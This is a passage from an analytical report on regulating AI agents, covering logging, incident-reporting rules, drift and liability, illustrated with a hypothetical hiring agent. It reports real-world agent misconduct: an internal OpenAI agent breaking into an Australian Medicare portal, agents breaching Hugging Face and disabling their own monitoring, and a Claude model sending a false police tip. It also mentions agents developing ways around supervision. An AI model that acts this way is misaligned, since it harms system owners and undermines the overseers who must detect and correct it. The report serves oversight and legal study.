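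Checking a random sample corrects few mistakes, and there is about a 12% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. The sample is more useful for measuring the error rate, though one employer's sample is small even for that. Suppose an employer raises the alarm when it finds five or more wrongful rejections in its monthly sample of 150. If the share of wrongful rejections rises from 1.3% to 3%, the employer has only about a 47% chance of noticing in the first month. The provider could detect the change almost at once by combining the samples of all 500 employers, so purchase contracts should require employers to share their results.

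Employers can also test the reviewers. The provider could add 20 invented applicants, all wrongly rejected, to a recruiter's pile without telling them. If the recruiter catches 15 of these and finds nine real mistakes, the pile probably contained about 12 real mistakes. Employers could also use the test to tell when a recruiter has started to approve everything.

Reviewing every rejection makes sense in the first weeks, or for a senior post with 30 applicants. For warehouse jobs, the recruiter would do better to read the two-column CVs and a small random sample.

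### Keeping logs

Overseers can review only the events that were recorded. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically so that people can trace risky situations and substantial modifications. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide differently.

For each application, the hiring agent's log should contain the model version, the instructions, every tool call, the score and the letter. Nannini and colleagues also want it to show whether a person or the agent started each action, what the overseer decided and why. Without that record, an employer can show only that it planned to supervise the agent, not that anyone did. The model developer, the provider and the employer should use the same reference number for each application so that an investigator can match their records. The agent should not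 have permission to edit the log.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short. Anthropic's July search missed its January 2026 breach, which the company found only later. By then, a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence. But logs of job applications contain a lot of personal data, which the GDPR does not let an employer keep indefinitely. An employer could compromise by deleting names and letters early and keeping the scores, versions and tool calls for longer.

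### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. The Code of Practice, the three state laws and Article 73 set different deadlines and define incidents differently.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Does a near miss count? |
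|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | National authority | No, but a separate duty covers known risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms involving a model with systemic risk, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No, but it can be a reason to repeat the assessment |
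| California | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Only the deception |
| New York | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the deception |
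| Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Only the deception |

In the states, the 24-hour report goes to the appropriate police or public safety agency. Deception counts as an incident if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Every other kind of incident in the New York State Senate's text requires actual harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not require companies to report a substantial danger that has not yet become an incident.

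The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), says Illinois generally chose the stronger version where the two earlier laws differed, and the state's 72-hour deadline follows that pattern. All frontier developers must report, but New York penalizes only large ones for failing to do so.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it cannot bind the hiring agent's provider before December 2027, when the rules that make recruitment systems high-risk take effect. The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

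If the hiring agent rejects women because they are women, that is a serious incident because it breaches EU equality law. The provider would normally have 15 days to report it, but might have only two if the agent did this in several EU countries. The employer must tell the provider immediately, and must itself report to the authority if it can't reach the provider. Misreading a CV because of its layout is probably not a serious incident, however many people are affected, unless the layout is linked to a protected group or the mistake breaches another duty that protects applicants' rights. If the agent leaks applicants' files, the GDPR already requires the employer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

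Short deadlines make early reports less complete. The AI Act allows an incomplete first report, and the states let developers amend theirs. Under the Code, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The public will learn little from the incident reports sent to the states. California's are exempt from public records requests, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). The state will instead publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. New York will do the same from 2028. Illinois will follow in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Members of the public can also report incidents, and in California they can do so through a Cal OES portal.

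### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or deleted anything.

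Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
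| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal | 89 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. It then waited four weeks to finish investigating, and has since accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's prime minister said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

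None of the rules in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's law was in force, but nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. The closest match is the Code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but even if a breach in Australia counts, that report would have gone to the EU's AI Office. Under these rules, reports go to authorities, and the developer doesn't have to warn the owner of the system its agent entered.

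If a stricter law had required OpenAI to warn the victim within 72 hours of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would still have gone 58 days without knowing that its portal had a flaw, which other attackers could have used in the meantime.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

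No state law would have required a report of this near miss, because nobody was hurt and sending the tip did not involve deceiving Anthropic to defeat its controls. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they might have questioned an innocent person long before Anthropic knew there was anything to correct.

In both cases the company found the problem by searching its own records, and the victim had not recognised it. Rules that apply after an incident can't take effect until someone notices it, and these deadlines start when the developer knows or has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. That gives a company a reason not to look very hard. A duty to monitor agents as they run, or to search the logs every week, would have helped more in June and July than a shorter deadline.

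Late reports still had some value. Services Australia found and began repairing a weakness, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after reviewing its models' actions on real websites. The harm was small enough that learning from it afterwards was tolerable. That would be much less tolerable for an agent that can move money or alter medical records, so such an agent needs limits on its actions before it runs.

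Legislators could also set up a system for reporting near misses. Ziosi and colleagues expect serious incidents to become more frequent, which makes early warnings more valuable. Requiring a report of every blocked action would make the few important reports hard to find. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for American aviation since 1976, is a workable model. Pilots and others report their own mistakes in confidence and, within limits, avoid penalties in return. An AI version could cover any case in which an agent acted on an outsider's system without permission, whether or not it did damage. It would have included both 2026 cases, although it could not have made the companies notice them sooner.

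### When a change requires a new assessment

An incident is one reason to reassess an agent, but most changes to an agent happen without an incident. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

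| Change to the hiring agent | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| New wording in interview invitations | No |
| Newer model, planned for and tested as documented | No |
| Unplanned change of model that makes rankings less accurate | Yes, if the agent may no longer meet the accuracy requirement |
| Access to the payroll | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Ranking staff for redundancy | Yes, because the purpose is new |

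A change that needs no new conformity assessment may still affect the employer's data protection assessment. If the employer tells the agent to favour applicants who live nearby, for example, the employer should check whether that assessment still holds.

The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law, offers a similar test for software updates. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, an update creates a new product when three conditions all hold: the update changes the original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. The test suits an update released on a particular day, but it is hard to apply to an agent whose behaviour changes gradually because of what it has stored in memory, since nobody has supplied anything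 new.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. For systems that keep learning after sale, the AI Act states that changes the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA express power to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

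- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application. This partly addresses ICLE's complaint that device approval does not suit software that keeps learning.

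The hiring agent's provider could write a plan for replacing the model with a newer version from the same developer. The new version would have to be wrong in at most 20 of 3,000 test rejections. A model with a 1% error rate would meet that limit only about 3% of the time. The new version would also have to pass the tests on blocked files and on CVs in two layouts. The provider would keep the old version ready to restore. The plan would not cover new tools.

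The provider can reduce the work of testing by running both versions on the same 3,000 applications. If the versions disagree about 60, recruiters need five hours to read those and see which version was right. This does not reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the provider still needs a test set with known answers.

The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, while the hiring agent's provider approves its own under internal control. The provider could write "the model may be updated to improve performance" and claim that it had foreseen every later change. Authorities should accept only plans that name the change and the test it must pass. Otherwise, few changes would count as substantial modifications.

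### Drift that nobody can trace

An agent can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that find new ways to combine their tools, build up memories over many sessions, or develop ways around supervision. They call this behavioural drift, and distinguish it from adaptation that the provider foresaw, tested and documented, such as choosing from a fixed list of tools. They argue that a provider unable to detect drift can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when assessed, and so can't show that it meets the requirements on logs, oversight, accuracy and monitoring. They conclude that if the agent is high-risk, it cannot now be sold lawfully in the EU.

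The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to recruitment. Nannini and colleagues describe them as already binding, but Gardhouse and colleagues record their delay to December 2027 and August 2028. Until they take effect, these rules don't stop a provider from selling a hiring agent whose behaviour drifts, though the GDPR still covers its use.

A provider might also argue that drift is not a modification, because nobody has changed the software. If regulators treat the agent's memory as data, this argument could spare the provider a new conformity assessment. The provider would still have to monitor the agent and keep it accurate throughout its life, because the Act requires this separately.

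A more promising reply is that providers can measure drift without explaining it. The hiring agent's provider could replay the same 300 applications every month. Some decisions will vary by chance, so the provider would first repeat the test on an unchanged agent to see how many. If three decisions normally differ and 12 differ this month, something has changed. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite a study by Rath that measures several kinds of drift, although it finds that agents' performance does not decline at a steady rate.

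Replaying old applications reliably detects only common faults. Even if all 300 results stay the same, up to 1% of decisions could still have changed by the 3/*n* rule, or 20 a month at one employer. The test would also miss an agent that behaves differently when it recognises the old applications. To prevent rarer faults, the provider has to restrict what can change.

Nannini and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They want providers to save the regular snapshots mentioned earlier, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a set limit. With the snapshots, a provider can rerun an old task under the old conditions to find out whether the agent has changed or just gave a different answer by chance.

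Their conclusion is therefore right about agents whose drift can't be traced, but providers can often avoid building such agents. The hiring agent clears its memory after each application, uses a fixed list of tools and runs on a known model version, so its provider has a good chance of noticing a change and finding the cause. A general office agent that keeps its own notes for a year and also screens applicants is much harder to check. A provider that can't save those notes and rerun old tasks with them should not offer the agent for recruitment.

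## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

If an agent harms someone despite monitoring, the victim cannot sue the agent itself, because it owns nothing and has no legal standing. Courts have to assign its acts to a person or a company, mostly using rules much older than AI. The rules differ for broken promises, careless conduct, defective products and discrimination, and several would not help an applicant whom the hiring agent wrongly rejected.

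### Promises an agent makes

Suppose the hiring agent emails a candidate a job offer at €40,000 a year, although the employer never meant it to make offers. The candidate accepts and resigns from another job.

In the United States, the starting point is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It allows a program to form a contract with a person or another program, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The official comments treat the program as a tool, so its user is responsible for the results. An employer whose agent agrees to a contract by email therefore can't escape it just because nobody approved the email.

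The employer could still argue that the candidate should have known something was wrong. If a human employee had sent the offer, a court would consider whether the employer had led the candidate to believe that the employee could make offers. An agent that writes from the recruitment mailbox and arranges the interviews gives that impression, but an offer at ten times the normal salary would be suspicious whoever sent it.

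Mistakes in a contract are harder to judge when software acted for both sides. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the program only followed fixed rules. That test would reveal little about an AI agent, because its programmers cannot foresee each offer it makes. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracts proposes that one party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if it knew or should have known that the other party could not reasonably have expected that action.

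Air Canada lost a related case in February 2024. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but this contradicted another page of the airline's website. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to an agent.

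A Chinese court reached the opposite result from the Air Canada case in January 2026. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a chatbot that gave the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and "promised" the user ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. It held that an AI has no civil legal status and so cannot make a declaration of intent, according to the business news site Huxiu. The court also found that the user could not reasonably have taken the promise as the company's commitment, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because an airline might well offer a bereavement fare. A job offer from a recruitment mailbox is closer to the Air Canada case.

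### Negligence when behaviour is unpredictable

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Showing that an agent behaved unpredictably may not protect the defendant, because courts usually require only that the defendant could foresee the type of harm. For example, anyone who sells a hiring agent can foresee that it will misread some CVs, even if they can't predict which ones.

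In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for how much care is enough. A defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant had a one-in-five chance of getting a job that would have saved them from losing €7,500 in pay. The average loss from a wrongful rejection is then €1,500.

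By the earlier estimates, having a recruiter check all rejections of two-column CVs costs one employer about €375 a month and prevents 12 wrongful rejections, or €18,000 of harm. Skipping this check would be careless by Hand's test. Checking the other rejections costs about €3,375 and prevents up to eight wrongful ones, or €12,000 of harm, so skipping that check might be careless too. If the average loss per wrongful rejection were only €300, the employer could reasonably skip the second check but not the first.

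Companies also argue that they could not have foreseen what other people would do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's claim that it could not have known what a user of its chatbot planned and had no duty to warn. This argument is less persuasive when the company's own agent does the damage, because no other person's decision comes between the product and the harm.

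California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers all three companies behind the hiring agent. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another company was more at fault. The victim still has to prove the claim.

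In many countries, a rejected job applicant would also find it harder to claim for negligence, because the law compensates injuries and damaged property much more readily than purely financial loss, and the applicant has lost only the chance of a wage.

### Comparing an agent with an employee

An employer usually has to pay for harm its staff cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A similar rule for agents would spare victims having to prove that a company was careless. The reasons behind the rule apply fairly well to agents, since the company chooses to use the agent, profits from it, can supervise it and is usually better able to pay than the victim.

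But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and software cannot legally be negligent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), suggest judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies that use them responsible. The hiring agent could be held to the standard of a careful recruiter, who would read both columns of a CV.

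Employers are also generally not liable when staff act for purposes of their own, so an employer might argue that the hiring agent was acting outside its job when it opened the payroll without instructions. Accepting this argument would excuse companies for the behaviour that makes agents risky, and in California it would come close to allowing the defence that AB 316 bars. A better rule would treat anything the agent does with the access its user gave it as part of its job.

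The comparison with an employee works least well when several companies control the agent. A recruiter normally has one employer, but three companies shape what the hiring agent does. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts often look at who controlled the work at the time. Here, the deployer controlled the recruitment, but only the other two companies could have corrected how the agent read a CV. The standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so courts would have to extend the law to treat agents as employees.

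### Making the agent a legal person

Legislators could give agents a legal status similar to that of companies, so that agents could have their own money and be sued. This could give victims a single defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but more than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not propose it. Utah and Idaho have since passed laws against AI personhood.

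The main objection to making an agent a legal person is that the companies behind it could give it too little money to compensate the people it harms. A fund of €1 million would compensate about 667 rejected applicants at €1,500 each. Without safeguards, the hiring agent's copies at 500 employers would wrongly reject that many people in two days. Legislators could require a larger fund or insurance, but they could require the same of the provider without making the agent a person. If they did make it a person, they would also have to decide whether the 500 copies are one person or 500, and whether a new model version inherits the old one's debts.

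### The EU's new rules on defective products

Product liability is strict, so a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. EU member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not make clear whether it covered software.

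The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Nannini and colleagues list the directive among the laws that apply to agent providers. The provider counts as the agent's manufacturer, and the model developer can also be liable if a defect in the model makes the agent defective.

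A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it learns. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arise after sale, but not if the cause is within their control and is either a software update or a lack of necessary security updates. A provider that switches its agent to a new model version remains liable if that version behaves dangerously.

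The directive also makes defects easier to prove, because a victim can rarely see how an agent works:

- If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
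- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Defendants can rebut these presumptions. In most countries they can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would not cover the hiring agent's trouble with two-column CVs, since a simple test reveals it.

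If a personal agent that goes on sale in January 2027 deletes a customer's family photos while tidying an online account, the customer can claim compensation. The directive covers the destruction of private data, as well as injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A company cannot claim if a coding agent deletes its production system, because the directive protects only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The rejected applicant also has no claim, unless the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness. According to the directive's preamble, financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not create liability by themselves.

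The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped the applicant more. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The proposal covered any harm that national fault-based law compensates, which can include discrimination. Critics thought it unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and withdrew it that October.

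### Services and products in Chinese law

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in such disputes. According to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the opinion has 24 articles and is the first of its kind from any country's highest court. China has no general AI law, so the opinion mainly explains how to apply existing laws.

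*以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the courts' newspaper 人民法院报, explains that a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute presumes fault or imposes liability without it. If a generative AI service produces content that harms someone's reputation or privacy, its provider is liable if it fails to take necessary measures after the victim complains. The rule is reasonable for a defamatory answer that the service might repeat, but it works badly for agents, because complaining cannot undo a letter or payment that has already been sent.

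The opinion deals separately with AI products and vehicles. The Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so the maker of a robot that injures someone may face stricter liability than the provider of a chatbot that gives a false answer. The Hangzhou court required fault because it classified the chatbot as a service. A hiring agent supplied online would probably also be a service, but in the EU it is a product wherever it runs.

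Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reports that the opinion refers to Article 1172 of the Civil Code for cases where a vehicle defect and a driver's mistake cause the same harm. That article divides liability by each party's share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are unclear. A similar rule would fit the case of the three companies behind the hiring agent.

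According to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the opinion's drafters argued that the Civil Code requires different liability rules for different uses of AI. Making liability depend on fault protects careful developers, but victims may be unable to prove fault. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) proposes keeping the fault requirement and making companies disclose evidence, much as the withdrawn EU proposal would have done.

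### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Two lawsuits in San Francisco may show how American courts treat an agent's acts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants a court order against unauthorised access to computers and is not asking for damages.

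LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). AB 316 only removes that defence, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June support that allegation, but the company says the leaders handling the response did not understand what the agents were doing.

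LASST's other difficulty is that it was not the victim. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show its own injury, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the breach. Hugging Face had demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but LASST's founder said LASST sued because Hugging Face was not taking action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

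California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face the same obstacle, because the state can sue on the public's behalf. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) announces that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices.

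Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably harms or threatens a community, such as pollution. The state will probably have to show that testing dangerous agents threatens the public, not just the companies they break into. Bonta says the breach was one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control. The state also alleges unfair competition and seeks civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by mid-November. Alabama's attorney general has also issued a subpoena over the breach, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

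Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts while disguised as an ordinary browser. The agent was doing what the customers wanted and had their permission, so the dispute is over whether it also needed Amazon's.

### One wrongful rejection, three possible defendants

Suppose the hiring agent rejects a warehouse worker in Germany in early 2028, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Her CV lists six years of experience in its right-hand column, but the agent recorded none. As in the first example of a misread CV, nobody had tested that layout or checked the rejection. She finds out only because she asks for an explanation and a copy of her data.

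A simple mistake may not entitle her to compensation, because private employers do not generally owe applicants a correct decision. Her position is much stronger if the mistake affects a protected group. Suppose she is disabled and used a template from a charity for disabled job seekers. Of the disabled applicants the agent rejects, 60% have two-column CVs, compared with 10% of other rejected applicants. The earlier estimates were that 8% of rejections are wrong for two-column CVs and 0.6% for other CVs. About 5% of the rejected disabled applicants were therefore wrongly rejected, compared with 1.3% of other rejected applicants.

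| Defendant | What she must prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Facts suggesting that the agent disadvantages disabled applicants, or a breach of data protection law that harmed her | The layout has nothing to do with disability |
| Agent provider | That it broke a duty owed to her, and that proper testing would have prevented the rejection | It owed applicants no duty over financial loss, and the employer chose not to review rejections |
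| Model developer | That the model was unfit for reading CVs and the developer should have prevented the harm | The provider chose the model for this task and should have tested it |

The employer is the easiest to sue. Under EU equality law, once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that an employer's refusal to give an applicant any information can count against it. Under the GDPR, if a breach caused her damage, the employer must compensate her unless it proves it was not in any way responsible. But German law normally gives her only two months after the rejection to make a discrimination claim in writing. If she would not have got the job even without discrimination, it also limits compensation for the discrimination itself to three months' pay, or €7,500 for a job that pays €30,000 a year.

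Her claim against the provider is weaker, because German negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss. An exception applies if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like her, but courts have not yet settled whether the AI Act's risk management duty is such a law. If it is, she could base her claim on the provider's failure to assess the risk.

American discrimination law may reach providers more directly. In July 2024 a federal judge let a lawsuit go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers using the software. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says more than 100 employers rejected him. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

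The model developer is the hardest to sue, because it sold a general-purpose model and may never have known about the hiring agent. A rejected applicant would have a better case against it if it had advertised the model as reliable at reading CVs, or had known about the layout problem and kept it from the provider.

An employer that has to pay an applicant compensation can try to recover the money from the provider, but providers often limit their liability by contract. Suppose the provider charges €10,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. If 100 applicants each win €7,500, the employer has to pay the remaining €740,000 itself.

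### Risk assessments as evidence

If the provider never assessed the hiring agent's risks, the applicant can argue that the provider was careless. She must also show that a competent assessment would have found the fault and led someone to fix it. The evidence is strong in her case, because re-reading a few dozen rejections of two-column CVs would very probably have revealed the fault. This would be harder to show for the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

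A poor risk assessment can damage a company's defence more than having none. If the assessment lists two-column CVs as a risk and a manager accepted that risk without giving a reason, a rejected applicant can use it to prove that the provider knew. If it describes the agent only as a scheduling tool, she can compare that description with the thousands of rejections in the logs. A thorough assessment helps a company show that it took reasonable care, but it does not defeat a product liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness.

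Both suits against OpenAI use the company's own disclosures. LASST relies on OpenAI's technical report about the breach, and Bonta cites OpenAI's statement that agents used inside the company had disabled monitoring. Companies may therefore be tempted to write less down. Some have lawyers direct sensitive assessments in the hope of keeping them confidential.

A legal duty to assess reduces this temptation, because having no records is then itself a breach. The EU's presumption against defendants that withhold evidence has a similar effect in product liability cases. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so a provider can fix the two-column fault without weakening its defence. Keeping the assessments out of court would encourage companies to write them more frankly, but it would deprive applicants of some of their best evidence. Courts could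 instead admit the assessments and give companies credit for any safeguards they added as a result.
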